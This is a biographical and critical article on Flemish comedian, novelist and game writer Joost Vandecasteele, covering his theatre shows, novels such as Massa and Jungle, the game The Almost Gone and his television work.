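# Joost Vandecasteele: Flemish comedian, novelist and newspaper columnist

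## Stand-up comedy, theatre and the first two books

Joost Vandecasteele (born 1979) is a Flemish comedian, theatre-maker, novelist, screenwriter and newspaper columnist. He lives in Brussels and writes mostly about big cities, especially Brussels. In *Episode 3* of the podcast Brussels Beer City, Eoghan Walsh introduced him as "a hard man to pin down" and listed his occupations as comedian, writer, playwright, activist and video game developer. Jan-Willem Geerinck, reviewing one of the later novels for the Flemish think tank Liberales, called him "our William Gibson, our Chuck Palahniuk, even our J. G. Ballard". Gibson writes novels about cyberspace, Palahniuk wrote *Fight Club*, and Ballard was an English author of novels in which tower blocks and motorways drive people mad.

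Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, has just under seven million inhabitants. Few writers or comedians can live off one trade in a market of that size, so many often combine stage work with books, television and newspapers. Public money helps, as does sharing a language with the Netherlands. The Amsterdam publisher De Arbeiderspers brought out Vandecasteele's first two books, and the Flemish Literature Fund gave him a working grant to write the second, *Opnieuw en opnieuw en opnieuw* (2010). In such a small market, the papers that review a writer may also employ him. By the 2013-14 season Vandecasteele had a column in the national daily De Standaard, whose praise his theatre had already used to sell tickets.

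Comedy in Brussels is also divided by language. The city is officially bilingual, but a comedian who works in Dutch performs for a minority of its residents. Rephrase Magazine's *Brussels Comedians Don't Do It For Fame*, written from inside the English-language scene, describes French comedy as more popular and concedes that there is a future "even in Flemish comedy". Vandecasteele's solo shows opened at the Kaaitheater, a Brussels arts theatre, and the venue shaped both what he made and who came to judge it.

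### Horror, PowerPoint and about six jokes

The theatre company Abattoir Fermé ("closed slaughterhouse") started in 1999 in a back room in Mechelen, a town between Brussels and Antwerp. In its note on *Testament*, Kaaitheater listed Vandecasteele, Stef Lernous, Nick Kaldunski and Tine Van den Wyngaert as the company's four members and described their plays as "existential horror theatre". Lernous alone wrote and directed *Testament*, which is about autopsies, graveyards and mourning. Vandecasteele co-wrote and co-directed *Tinseltown*, which the company performed in Brussels the same spring. Its characters chase a dream in a version of Hollywood where everybody gets one chance.

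*Tinseltown* was the middle part of the Chaos Trilogy, between *Indie* and *Lalaland*. For its tenth anniversary, in December 2009, the company reworked all three into a marathon, with text by Lernous and Vandecasteele. The programme for Kaaitheater's *Party in the crypt of the monstre sacré Wilfried Pateet-Borremans* (2009) describes the evening's setting, Lalaland, as a metropolis where the apocalypse has already begun. Dogs roam the corridors of the skyscrapers, people spit on each other to keep cool, and the superheroes would rather kill themselves quietly than go on living among Hitler clones and "electronics junkies". The central character, Pateet-Borremans, is an old stage director who puts on a play using an artificial universe he has grown in a box, with a Milky Way in which life evolves.

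The profession of the box's owner suggests that the target is the theatre director who thinks he is God. A reader today may take the box for a computer simulation, but Kaaitheater's summary doesn't mention a computer. Technology was certainly one of the play's themes, since De Morgen's critic called *Indie* "an intelligent play about theatre, politics, consumption, scientific progress and technology". The electronics addicts are one of many kinds of casualty in the city.

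Vandecasteele also helped to make *Moe maar op en dolend* (Tired, but Up and Wandering), in which the company used almost no words. On its page for the show, Kaaitheater promised raw images of violence, fantasy, death and "disturbed eroticism" over a sound montage by the musician Kreng, and quoted De Morgen's description, "Twin Peaks served neat", a reference to David Lynch's television series. By then Abattoir Fermé had earned nominations in 2005 and 2007 for the TheaterFestival, a yearly Flemish festival that shows a selection of the past season's productions. Kaaitheater also lists Union Suspecte, another Flemish company, among Vandecasteele's collaborators.

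Kaaitheater billed his solo show *Otaku* (2009) as a "theatrical documentary" in which Vandecasteele would try to answer what it called the most important question ever, "So what?", using facts, predictions, charts, reconstructions, opinions "and about six jokes". The title is a Japanese word for somebody absorbed in a hobby such as comics or games. Kaaitheater also described the show as a PowerPoint performance on the loss of freedom and the recapture of the future, but did not specify who or what was taking the freedom away. Part of the comedy probably came from the format, since slides and charts are usually associated with business presentations.

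*Otaku* opened in 2009 at Spoken World, a Kaaitheater festival, and was selected for the TheaterFestival in 2010. According to Kaaitheater's *In Onaanvaardbare Staat* page, it was the first comedy show ever selected. Kaaitheater produced *Otaku* and had reason to promote it, but the claim is a matter of record, and the theatre was still making it in 2020. Vandecasteele probably benefited from working with an arts theatre and a company the festival already knew, because stand-up mostly tours its own circuit, where theatre juries have less reason to look.

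Kaaitheater's page for *Confusing times*, a project from the 2011-12 season, quotes favourable lines from two newspaper reviews of Vandecasteele. A four-star review in De Morgen described "a new sound, at the place where comedy, theatre and Powerpoint performance meet", and De Standaard wrote, "Please let this voice be heard." For *Confusing times*, Vandecasteele wrote a speech for two working politicians, the liberal Gwendolyn Rutten and the socialist Pascal Smet, to deliver live in the theatre. He was then to perform a short version of *Otaku* himself. The announcement does not describe the content of the speech.

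In the following season he made *Sorry voor alles* (Sorry for Everything) with Joris Van den Brande for Bronks, a Brussels theatre for young audiences. A year later, Kaaitheater called it "acclaimed" when advertising his next solo, *In Onaanvaardbare Staat* (In an Unacceptable State). The title puns on the Dutch word *staat*, which means both a condition and a country. Les Archives du spectacle dates the show's creation to 2013 and lists two performances in the Kaaistudio's, Kaaitheater's smaller house, with Vandecasteele as deviser and performer. Kaaitheater billed it as a comedy show that questioned "both comedy and show", about the period between the elections and Flemish emancipation. Belgium was due to vote in May 2014, and Flemish autonomy was a current political issue.

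Another solo, *Habeus Corpus*, also opened at the Kaaistudio's. The next was due to premiere on 5 May 2020, but the theatre cancelled it because of the coronavirus. The announcement, Kaaitheater's *Culturo Says No* (2020), prints a short first-person manifesto in which the speaker is tired of marches and shouting and calls for "confusion as resistance". Vandecasteele had made much the same point in his own name a few years earlier, in an interview with the English-language paper Flanders Today that his later publisher, Lebowski Publishers, reprinted. He said that making people angry is easy and that anybody who wants change should confuse them and make them think.

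### From the stage to the page

He was publishing fiction before *Otaku*. His page on DBNL, the digital library of Dutch literature, lists a piece called "Hoe ik Jehova uit de Getuige kreeg" (How I Got Jehovah out of the Witness) in the 2007 volume of the literary magazine De Revisor. Two years later his first book, the story collection *Hoe de wereld perfect functioneert zonder mij* (How the World Functions Perfectly without Me), opened with "Hoe ik God uit het meisje kreeg" (How I Got God out of the Girl). The later story is very likely a reworking of the earlier piece, because the girl in it has just left a sect.

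Vandecasteele revised and retitled the collection for its seventh printing, *Generatie B* (2017), which keeps the old title as an alternative. It contains ten stories, and the longest, the former title story, takes up more than fifty pages.

The opening story is built like a comedy routine, with the narrator numbering his memories of one night from one to nine. He meets a woman who wants to shed twenty-eight years of devotion, and he supposes that sex with him is the cure. The jokes come fast. His father, he tells her, left his mother by sending a farewell letter to a magazine's readers' column. Having kept no copy, he left the printed issue on the table with a note giving the page number. The woman does not ask whether any of this is true. In the ninth item the police find her dead in the hotel bath, and readers who have been laughing along with the narrator have to go back over everything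 he failed to notice.

Technology matters most in the second story, "Genesis: CityBis". Shopping centres remove their benches to keep loitering teenagers away, but people still feel unsafe, so the owners add guards, screenings and cameras. These measures work so well that customers find the outside world grim by comparison and refuse to go home. Children cling to the pillars at closing time, and search parties go out at night to look for hidden families. The owners respond by building flats on top of the shops and renting them to customers. CityBis, the largest of these complexes, has room for a thousand residents, who only need to leave to earn the money they will spend inside.

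The narrator goes there to visit Evy, a permanent resident. She is planning a national Sorry Day, with slavery as its first theme and chocolate and board games as merchandise. It is unclear whether *Sorry voor alles* grew out of this joke. Giant screens show advertisements non-stop. In one, a suicide bomber walks into a disco, accepts a cola from a beautiful girl and decides to stay and dance. Afterwards the narrator cannot find the way out. He draws maps on paper napkins, sleeps in a toilet and starts to forget the world outside. After six days the staff find him, put him out with four shopping vouchers and ban him from the building. They add his photograph to a file of unwanted customers, "probably as the only white person", he says.

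That last remark is the story's sharpest point about surveillance. The narrator assumes that the file exists to keep out people who are not white, and that he is in it by accident. The cameras themselves are not very effective, since a man can live in a lavatory for most of a week before anybody comes for him. The story also has no artificial intelligence. Evy watches the narrator from her table and steers him through the crowd by phone, although her directions make a present-day reader think of an app. The building traps him with its constant light and temperature and its escalators that lead nowhere, and so do the trained sales staff, who ask "How can I help?" because "Can I help?" would let him say no. Geerinck's comparison with Ballard fits this story well.

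The collection won a prize for first books, which Lebowski's English biography calls the "Flemish First Novel Award", although the book is a volume of stories. Traficantes de Sueños' author page *Vandecasteele, Joost* lists a Spanish edition for sale in Madrid.

*Opnieuw en opnieuw en opnieuw* (Again and Again and Again), a 312-page novel subtitled "a Neo-Spartan hard-boiled love tragedy", followed in 2010. Vandecasteele divided it into volumes and issues, like a comic book series. The novel is set in the city of Neo-Sparta, which also appears in the first story of the collection, at least in the revised text, where two people in bed see the city's mayor in a damp patch on the ceiling.

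The first issue opens in a hotel room, where Penny, a rebel leader, has come to meet Alex, the chief inspector whom the city regards as its last hero. They are in the middle of a war that the two of them started. Penny then tells the story from the beginning. A false job advertisement lured her to the city, where she became a prostitute. She killed a client who was raping her, and after she slept with Alex, he kept her name out of the police report. They went on meeting for years. Vandecasteele credits the idea partly to the German dramatist Heinrich von Kleist, presumably meaning *Penthesilea*, Kleist's tragedy about an Amazon queen and Achilles, who fall in love while their armies fight each other outside Troy. Penny and Alex have the same initials as Penthesilea and Achilles, and the café where she first sees him is called Troy's.

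Machines hardly figure in these chapters, which mention a television that the hotel has left on a pornographic channel with the sound off, and the sirens and explosions of an ordinary street war. The prologue hints at machines more strongly. An unnamed woman, shut in a room since her first day at work, sees images of the future every day, and each new batch of information erases some of her own memories. She resembles an overfull disk, but Vandecasteele gives her no equipment, and the prophetess of Greek tragedy is an older model for her.

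Minte Kamphuis (2010), who reviewed both books in Ons Erfdeel, a journal on the culture of Flanders and the Netherlands, was unimpressed. Neo-Sparta is full of gangs of ultra-right businessmen, rival sects and tent camps of outcasts, and Kamphuis enjoyed some of the inventions, such as mini atomic bombs by the toy brand Fisher-Price. But Kamphuis found little to laugh at, thought the characters lifeless, and felt that the reader could not tell what any of it was for. One gang starts a revolution just to try something else and see what happens. Kamphuis thought a writer could do something interesting with such nihilism, but that Vandecasteele had not, and that promising ideas kept getting lost in descriptions of fights and parties.

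The complaint about motive is a little unfair to Penny. By the end of the first issue, somebody has murdered one of the prostitutes and nobody is looking for the killer. Penny has warned Alex that the women will settle the matter themselves, and she has good reason to take up arms. Alex's reasons are much less clear. Other judges thought better of the novel, which was shortlisted in 2010 for the BNG Literature Prize, a Dutch award for younger writers. Vandecasteele's third book, *Massa*, was shortlisted for the same prize in 2012.

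Kamphuis attributed the favourable press to Vandecasteele's constant presence in the media, where being visible and having a big mouth apparently helped. That suspicion is reasonable in a market where critics and columnists share a newspaper, but it explains a friendly review more easily than a prize and a shortlisting. She also wondered, more convincingly, whether literature was the right medium for him, since the strongest pages in both books were the ones closest to stand-up, with quick, hard jokes about the world as it is. "CityBis" supports this, as does the best scene in the first issue of the novel, in which Penny offers to make up a boyfriend so that Alex will feel better and invents Wouter, an accountant with small round glasses who keeps breaking things.

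In the Flanders Today interview, Vandecasteele said that a book can build whole worlds for a fraction of what a film costs, but that nobody in Flanders was using books that way. Instead, he said, "small ideas and pretty penmanship thrive" there.

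## The internet, companies and surveillance in Massa and Jungle

Despite that complaint, Vandecasteele starts his next novel on a small scale. *Massa* (2012, reissued in 2019) opens in the toilet of a Brussels café, where a young woman called Margot is waiting for her cleaner to go home. The cleaner came with the flat, which belonged to Margot's ex-boyfriend, and Margot doesn't know how to dismiss somebody she never hired. Every Thursday from eleven to one, she wanders from café to shop to library. She carries her laptop and all her personal things because she once came home to a blaring television and decided the cleaner had no respect for privacy. While Margot is in the toilet, a stranger comes in and sobs on the other side of the door, and Margot keeps quiet until the stranger has gone.

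The epigraph, "Earth is the alien planet now," is a line by William Gibson, the novelist to whom Geerinck later compared Vandecasteele. It suits the book because most of the technology in the opening chapters was already in readers' homes in 2012.

### Margot and Blurred Inc

Margot has a degree with "communication" in its title and gives up most jobs after about a week. The job centre summons her, but its only Dutch-speaking adviser is on holiday. By the third appointment the adviser has resigned, probably tired of being bullied and sitting alone in the canteen, and a French-speaking colleague has taken over her files, including Margot's. In broken but aggressive Flemish, he calls Margot a parasite and threatens to stop her benefit.

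Margot spends her nights online. Towards dawn one Tuesday, a pop-up window appears with her full name in it, although she has always been careful about leaving her details anywhere. She closes it, but it comes straight back. It advertises nothing and contains only one question, whether she has already visited a certain job site. After a few seconds it disappears, so she has to look the site up on Google herself. Most of the vacancies there are abroad, and the only one in Brussels is freelance work for a company called Blurred Inc. She sends in a very short CV and receives an invitation three days later.

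Vandecasteele does not explain who sent the pop-up or how they got the name. The senders needed little other information, because Margot was curious enough to respond.

Blurred Inc occupies the top floor of a townhouse at the less wealthy end of the Avenue Louise, above a lawyer's offices. Two people of unearthly beauty sit typing in one room and seem to be the entire staff. Their boss, who introduces himself only as the Benelux Branch Manager, skips the interview and spends the time persuading Margot that the company is good enough for her. The firm specialises in work that multinationals don't want to do, can't do or don't dare to do. Six months later she still has no idea how many people work there. No colleague ever contacts her, and the manager sends all her instructions by email.

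At first she polishes websites and makes speeches to shareholders easier to understand. Then she starts to receive complete corporate strategies, hundreds of pages on markets and share prices, with requests to make them a little hipper and more readable. She never understands the material, which is like a foreign language whose grammar changes every day. But nobody ever sends her work back, and the pay is generous. She expects somebody to expose her as a cheat at any moment.

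Companies now give much of this work to chatbots, which critics also accuse of producing fluent summaries without understanding. Vandecasteele was more likely joking about the clients. If everybody is satisfied when Margot rewrites a business plan that means nothing to her, the plan may not have meant much to them either.

Robots come up once, when Margot describes her job on her Facebook profile. She compares herself to theologians at MIT who try to cram an awareness of God into soulless robots, just as she tries to make beauty out of memos, annual reports and PowerPoint slides. A real theologian, Anne Foerst, worked with MIT's robot builders in the 1990s, though she was more interested in what robots could teach people about themselves. Margot's comparison is mostly a boast, but it is also an admission that the annual reports are as soulless as the robots.

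### Websites that nobody made

Just before the pop-up appears, Vandecasteele interrupts Margot's story for a paragraph to describe what has happened to the internet. The narrator says it no longer belongs to us. About ten years into the millennium, it began to claim independence and became a virtual state beside our own, with its own economy. The first evidence was a number of websites that appeared without anybody having created them. Researchers found that these sites plundered "genetic material" from the pages around them and assembled their own contents from it. Nobody knew how many there were, or whether they were in contact with each other. The scientists could report only that the sites were so fragile that too many visitors might kill them. Some people called them the first sign of a new, self-regulating virtual life, and others an error in an unfinished system.

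The first edition, published by De Bezige Bij Antwerpen, has the same wording, so Vandecasteele did not revise the passage for the reissue in light of later technology.

A reader today might take it as a description of AI. Language models, the software behind chatbots, also depend on other people's writing. Developers train them on huge amounts of text, much of it from the web, and the models use the patterns in that text to produce new text. Writers and newspapers have gone to court over this, accusing the developers of something like "plunder". People also disagree about whether the odd behaviour of such systems is a sign of something like a mind or just a fault.

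The websites in *Massa* differ from language models, which companies build at great expense and people use to get things done. Nobody built the websites or uses them for anything. They don't answer questions or solve problems, and Vandecasteele does not describe them learning. Nothing they do would take intelligence if a person did it. The phrase "genetic material" instead suggests artificial life, a field in which researchers write small programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for space in a computer's memory. Another possible model is the scraper site, which automatically copied text from other pages to earn money from advertisements. The web was full of these sites around 2010. Without the owner and the advertisements, a scraper site is close to what the narrator describes.

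Vandecasteele sets these events at about the time he was writing, so the passage is a tall story about the present, not a forecast, told in the style of a science report. Its best detail is that the websites are so fragile that visitors destroy them, when ordinary websites need visitors to survive.

Margot then finds some websites that people did make and that have had fewer than a hundred visitors. On one, whose name means "how much more beautiful everything is when nobody is looking", a man has posted 237 portraits of his own cancer as a monstrous child, with titles such as "Cancer's First Day at School". This site is much stranger than anything the scientists report, and it also depends on a small audience. The websites without makers do not reappear in the chapters about Blurred Inc and Margot's love affair, where Vandecasteele turns to people who hide what they have made.

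### Advertising in disguise

Margot's boyfriend Henry, who stays for thirty-one months, works for an advertising agency. On their first date he takes her to a cinema hired by a game developer. A boy barely seventeen years old, flown in from rural Russia, tries out the new expansion of a horror game on the big screen in front of journalists and costumed fans. In the game's story, millions of Africans swim to Europe. Europe bombs the sea and shoots at them from helicopters, and the survivors walk east to the Pacific. The player is a supersoldier sent into the emptied Africa to deal with mutants. The audience cheers the headshots. When the screen goes dark and everybody leaves for drinks, the boy keeps playing until a man taps him on the shoulder.

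Nobody at the party remarks on the plot, and neither does the narrator. Their silence is uncomfortable, probably on purpose. Vandecasteele told Flanders Today that games now have challenging storylines and that people still dismiss them as something "for teenage nerds", so it would be wrong to read the scene as an attack on games in general.

Henry's agency makes advertisements that don't look like advertisements, because customers can no longer stand advertising. It sells new soft drinks only in night shops, where the "cool kids" go, since an internal calculation values one well-chosen cool kid at 253 imitators. Thirteen-year-old girls get expensive clothes for free so that they will show them off in the playground. A shaky film of a thirty-eight-car pile-up spreads online, and only one car comes out almost undamaged, with a few dents to make the film believable. Actors pose as tourists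 and ask passers-by to take their picture with the latest phone. Supposedly illegal graffiti contain codes that lead to supposedly uncensored websites paid for by a company. The narrator says that we lost our reality in one generation and that nobody seemed to mind very much.

People with ordinary cameras and a budget could do all of this. The internet helps spread the film, but the deception works only if viewers think a stranger made it for no particular reason. Long after the relationship ends, Margot stays indoors, partly to avoid feeling like a consumer all the time. Her flat offers little protection, since the pop-up reached her there.

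By this point Margot can seldom tell who is behind anything. The Spanish blurb on LoveReading's *Audiobooks by Joost Vandecasteele* opens with a question that could be hers: how do you win a war if you don't know who the enemy is? The war is a computer war, set in a technological future with present-day politics. According to the blurb, Vandecasteele includes WikiLeaks founder Julian Assange, the hackers of Anonymous, Facebook, Apple, Occupy Wall Street, the Arab Spring and the Spanish *indignados*, who camped in city squares in 2011 to protest against austerity. The title refers both to the mass media and to a world where everything happens on a mass scale.

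The Dutch blurb, on the site of the Online Bibliotheek, a Dutch public library service, is about Margot instead. She has an exceptional talent, works on the edge of the law and goes deeper and deeper into Blurred Inc's hidden world, until her ambition is beyond all reason and she can't go back. Judging by the two blurbs, she seems to get involved in the war through the companies rather than the protesters, but neither blurb describes the ending.

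*Stuurloze kroniek* (Rudderless Chronicle), Hans Demeyer's (2013) essay on *Massa* in the Flemish literary magazine Dietsche Warande en Belfort, has a title that sounds like Kamphuis's complaint about the previous novel. Prize juries were again more favourable. *Massa* was on the BNG shortlist in 2012 and the 2013 longlist of the Libris Literature Prize, a major Dutch award for novels. It also came out in Spanish as *Masa*, and the library supplier OverDrive lists a 2015 audiobook of the translation, read by Carlos Diblasi.

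### Brussels, Schiphol and Kazakhstan in Jungle

By 2016 Vandecasteele had moved from De Bezige Bij Antwerpen to Lebowski. The narrator of *Jungle* (2016) is a writer whose publisher has gone out of business, and he takes any work he is offered. His first job is a new level for a popular video game. Later commissions take him to Madrid, where outcasts live underground, to an uprising in Kazakhstan and to Tokyo. His own city, which is under siege from within, is the strangest place of all, according to the Dutch blurb on BookBeat, an audiobook service.

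The siege consists of increasingly absurd protests. Cyclists ride around inside aluminium frames the size of cars and cause traffic jams. The Anti-Customers join the queue whenever a new shop opens and tell the people in it about wars and diseases until nobody feels like buying anything. They are using Henry's method against the people who paid for it. The shops can't object, because telling stories is not slander.

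A group of women called Good Hatred encourages others to yawn loudly at men who harass them in the street. Some men respond with violence and tell the police they felt provoked by the suggestion that they were boring. Hackers called The Anarchist Atheist Amigos, who never shorten their name because they hate abbreviations, then come to the women's aid. They break into several men's webcams, photograph their faces while they are looking at pornography and put the pictures on posters, with a message to the men that the street is not a screen.

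The narrator tells this as one more prank. He never says that the men on the posters had harassed anybody, and they seem to have been targeted just for watching pornography at home. Vandecasteele's characters use a secret police technique for a cause most readers will share, and it is hard to tell whether he wants readers to object.

A few pages later the narrator sees people who are hiding from cameras. Some have glued small LED lamps above their eyebrows, so that their heads appear on the security screens as patches of light. Others have painted geometrical shapes on their cheeks to prevent a computer from matching their faces to its database. The lamps hide the face from both guards and computers, while the paint only interferes with the software, which has to detect the usual pattern of light and dark around the eyes, nose and cheekbones before it can compare a face with the database.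 The American artist Adam Harvey had designed make-up on this principle a few years earlier. It worked on the face detectors of the time, but later ones are much harder to evade.

Facial recognition is AI in the ordinary sense, and the self-made websites in *Massa* never do it. Vandecasteele gives it one sentence and is more interested in the disguise, lamps worn over the eyebrows. The lamps make the wearer extremely easy to spot in the street, so they only help in a city where the police leave surveillance to cameras.

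The journey to Kazakhstan begins with an email from a company that works for the European Union. It contains no name, only a request to phone. The woman he eventually speaks to says that she found him by word of mouth, because he has "a thing with cities". He has to write about ten pages to tempt readers into a 400-page information kit on the coming world expo in Astana, the capital. The text may be funny or critical, but it must not make fun of anything or be offensive. The company will pay him on delivery, though less than Margot earned for much the same job at Blurred Inc.

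He flies from Schiphol, the Amsterdam airport, which he thinks uses its futuristic image as an excuse to leave all the work to the traveller. Passengers arrange their seats, print their boarding passes and label their suitcases, which they then put into a tube that looks like an incubator. He expects they will soon have to give the safety instructions too. Only the search for explosives is still a job for professionals. Half the passengers are drunk, and one young man is so unsteady that he can't keep his feet on the marks in the body scanner. One employee has to hold him up while another pats him down.

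At the border in Almaty, by contrast, a human official hides behind a machine. The officer points at an old security camera, which may not even work, and the narrator has to answer every question into the lens. "How long?" the officer asks, and the narrator says one week. The officer says that he understands, and asks again. After several rounds, when both are close to panic or rage, the narrator realises that the word is "alone". He then has to turn around slowly for the camera, which nobody before him had to do. It is the funniest scene about surveillance in either novel, though the camera's only role is to keep the two men from looking at each other.

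In Astana his taxi drops him at the Hilton, for which he has a printed voucher in English and Russian, but the hotel has not opened yet. A man in black pushes him away from the locked doors while he waves the voucher and shouts "Me guest". On the way to other lodgings he passes a building site for a gated town whose ten thousand residents will never have to leave it. The idea is the same as in "CityBis", at ten times the size, but the narrator now reports it as a fact about a real city, along with similar projects in Myanmar, Egypt and Congo.

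### Reviews, and the date of Vel

These comparisons explain why Flanders Today thought some sections of *Jungle* read more like a newspaper column than a novel. It also found the characters sometimes one-dimensional. Both criticisms are fair. The Astana chapter could run in a weekend supplement almost unchanged, and the reader learns little about Mona, the woman whom the narrator suspects of arranging his commissions, beyond her whisper and her talent for finding strange houses. The review was enthusiastic overall, praising the book's pace, originality and social conscience and calling it one of the more exhilarating experiences in current Flemish fiction. A chapter that resembles a column is also not necessarily bad. The scenes at the two airports are better than most of the street protests, which go by too quickly for the narrator to take part in them.

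In the same article Vandecasteele explained why he put games and the internet into his novels. He said that literature will become extinct if writers keep producing the same novels for the same readers, and that they should stop writing only for people's "mums and dads". He also believed that city life shapes how people behave and brings out the best and worst in them.

The reviewer counts *Jungle* as Vandecasteele's fifth novel, but the books covered so far add up to only four, even with the story collection. The missing one must be *Vel* (Skin), which was still forthcoming in the 2013-14 season as a novel about the debate on men and women. It had therefore very probably appeared by the end of 2015. The 2021 date on OverDrive is for an edition from SAGA Egmont, a digital publisher whose edition of *Opnieuw en opnieuw en opnieuw*, a novel from 2010, has the same date.

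The Dutch library service lends the novel as a digital audiobook, so it certainly exists. The publisher's description on Online Bibliotheek's *Vel* page opens with the question of whether men and women are equal. It presents the novel as a story that tests power, attraction and passion between them, and as a response to the current MeToo debate. MeToo spread around the world in October 2017, so if the reviewer's count is right, the publisher linked an older novel to it. The description ends with praise from De Standaard for Vandecasteele's "guerrilla prose" as unique in Flemish literature. Lebowski had used what looks like the same line, in English, to sell *Jungle*.

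## A video game, television, later novels and newspaper columns

The narrator of *Jungle* writes a level for a video game, and Vandecasteele was already working on a real game when *Jungle* came out in 2016. That game, *The Almost Gone* (2020), is a narrative game in which the player uncovers the story of a dead girl and her family. He wrote the story to go with other people's pictures.

### The Almost Gone

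In June 2015 the Dutch Foundation for Literature, a public fund that mostly supports writers and translators, put out a call for literary games. Vandecasteele was looking for such a challenge, according to *Happy Volcano's 'The Almost Gone' wins the Big PC Indie Pitch*, a news item from the regional business network Leuven MindGate. He entered with Happy Volcano, a small studio in the Flemish city of Leuven. A month later the fund chose their project from fifty as one of two finalists to receive a production budget.

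Jeroen Janssen, David Prinsmel and Peter Maasen had founded the studio in December 2013 and spent a year of weekends on their first game, *Lava Fever*, for mobile phones. They wanted their next game to be driven by a story. Playgrounds' *Happy Volcano* (2023), a profile written for a conference in Breda, explains that they teamed up with an established writer because the writing had to be excellent. A novelist's name probably also helped with a jury from a literary fund. The Flemish audiovisual fund VAF later paid for preparation and production. Janssen still had to take on client work because, in his view, there are too many great games and not enough players.

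Vandecasteele wrote the game's story after seeing the first drawings. On the game's website, Happy Volcano quotes him as saying that the colourful world excited him as soon as he saw them, and that his job was to "inject a dark exciting story in this very inviting atmosphere". He had built the worlds of his novels himself, but here he had to decide what had gone wrong in a world somebody else had created.

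The player plays Emily, who has recently died and is stuck between life and death. She moves through dioramas, small three-dimensional rooms that look like parts of a doll's house. The player can turn each room to see behind the furniture, and can pick up objects, combine them and use them to get into the next room. The player works out what happened to Emily from the few lines of text that come with some objects and from what people have left lying about. *Uncover the truth behind the dioramas of The Almost Gone, now available!*, the launch announcement from the publisher Playdigious, describes five chapters that lead from Emily's home through deserted streets to apartment blocks and abandoned hospitals.

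This form is awkward for a novelist, who normally decides the order in which the reader learns things. A player may search the rooms in any order and miss an object on the far side of a wardrobe. The puzzles give the writer back some control, because players must solve them to reach the next room and read anything in it. But each text has to be short and make sense to someone who has just spent ten minutes looking for a key.

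The plot changed during development. Janssen described an earlier version in PC Games Insider's *The PC Indie Pitch interviews*, after the game had won a contest in Cologne in August 2017. In it, the girl had to repair the "moments of death" of people who had died in the same second as her, so that they could pass over. At the end she would choose between life and death. Janssen said that her own story was about a broken family and that the game definitely needed a trigger warning. The finished game seems to focus more on Emily's family and neighbourhood. Keza MacDonald, who reviewed it for The Guardian, summed up their secrets as addiction, abuse, neglect and murder.

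*The Almost Gone* won best mobile game at the Belgian Game Awards in 2016, four years before its release. Juries at two European industry events honoured it in 2018, the year in which Happy Volcano had originally planned to release it. At the Cologne contest, ten to fifteen developers went from table to table with a laptop and had about five minutes with each group of judges. The format suited *The Almost Gone*, which had a striking look and a premise that fits in one sentence.

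The game finally came out on computers, the Nintendo Switch and iPhones on 25 June 2020, seven weeks after the cancelled premiere of *Culturo Says No*. The Android version had appeared ten days earlier. Reviewers who played it to the end agreed less than the juries had, and its average score on the review aggregator Metacritic was 67 out of 100. Almost all of them liked the pictures, but opinions of the story varied widely. Nintendo Life gave the game eight out of ten and called the narrative "carefully considered", while Oli Welsh of Eurogamer found it "clod-hopping and cliched". MacDonald gave the game three stars out of five, admiring the discipline of the puzzles but finding too many themes and an opaque ending.

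The studio had left the story ambiguous on purpose because it wanted a "Lynchian" experience, after the director David Lynch. That explains the ending but doesn't answer MacDonald's other objection. The game deals with addiction, abuse, neglect and murder a few lines at a time, and Adventure Gamers, a more sympathetic website, also thought it too short to examine its themes in any depth.

Several reviewers also thought that the translation weakened the writing. MobyGames credits only Vandecasteele under "Writing" for *The Almost Gone*, but it also lists an editor and story consultant, a sensitivity reader, a company that produced the English version and a further English translator, Laura Watkinson. Any of them may be responsible for the phrasing that English-speaking critics disliked. Rock Paper Shotgun recommended the game but also complained that its plot piled one misery on another. The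 plot is more likely to be the work of Vandecasteele and the studio. Belgian judges liked the game more and named it game of the year in both the mobile and the PC and console categories at the 2021 Belgian Game Awards.

### Television and the two Generatie Bs

Vandecasteele also wrote for television during the five years it took to make the game. IMDb lists him as a writer on five Flemish series up to the spring of 2024. He was a contributing writer on *Chaussée d'Amour* (2016), named after a road near Sint-Truiden known for its brothels. That credit usually means somebody else was in charge of the scripts. He is credited with one episode of *Generatie B* (2017) and one of *We Need to Talk* (2021). IMDb doesn't give a number of episodes for *Exen* (Exes, 2023) or *Groeien & Bloeien* (Growing and Flourishing, 2024), so it is unclear how much of them he wrote.

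These figures may be unreliable because users supply much of IMDb's information. IMDb also lists Vandecasteele as a producer of *The Almost Gone*, but MobyGames credits him only for the writing and lists other people as producers.

He has acted in six series, usually for an episode or two. He played a barman and a newsreader in *Generatie B*, and Sammy Silber in three episodes of *Rough Diamonds* (2023), a drama about a family of Antwerp diamond dealers.

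Vandecasteele's 2009 story collection received the new title *Generatie B* in 2017, the year of his television series of the same name. The publisher probably renamed the book to match the series. The dates make it unlikely that the series is a simple adaptation of the book. Vandecasteele may still have reused ideas from the stories in his script, as he has reused his own material before, but the shared title is poor evidence of it.

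### Koen B and the lockdown of Brussels

His later novels include *Bella*, *Wraakengel* (Avenging Angel) and *Verlos ons van het kwaad* (Deliver Us from Evil), which takes its title from the Lord's Prayer and is about the fear of terrorism in Brussels, his own city. It returns to November 2015, when the authorities shut down much of Brussels a week after gunmen and suicide bombers had killed 130 people in Paris. The novel almost certainly dates from 2021 or later, because the narrator knows about the life sentence that a French court gave Ayoub El Khazzani in December 2020 for attacking a train from Brussels to Paris in August 2015.

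The novel opens by comparing the whole city to a computer in sleep mode, which will start up again only when somebody enters the password, the number three. Belgium rates the threat of terrorism on a scale from one to four, and as long as "analyses", intercepted threats and guesswork add up to four, everybody has to stay indoors without being told why.

The narrator is furious about this, and about the official advice to defeat hatred by having a good time. He compares it to putting out a fire with slips of paper with the word "water" on them. He asks whether people really thought that after enough drunken conga lines and Easter brunches, the terrorists would come shuffling out of their cave in tears, with their pornographic videotapes in a shopping bag. Meanwhile, the authorities use every available channel to scream at the population to stay calm.

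Then Koen B comes in. He is a thirty-five-year-old divorced IT support engineer with a six-year-old son, Felix, and he lives in Kuregem, a neighbourhood near the Brussels-South railway station. He could often work from home but goes to the office at least twice a week to avoid feeling like a complete cliché. He once mentioned at the coffee machine that he doesn't really follow the news.

Vandecasteele tells Koen's story as if someone were already investigating a crime, though he doesn't announce one in these pages. The "B" suggests a suspect, because Belgian newspapers often print a suspect's first name and only the initial of the surname. Colleagues would later describe Koen as thoughtful, even a little gloomy, which is the kind of thing people tell reporters after a coworker has done something terrible.

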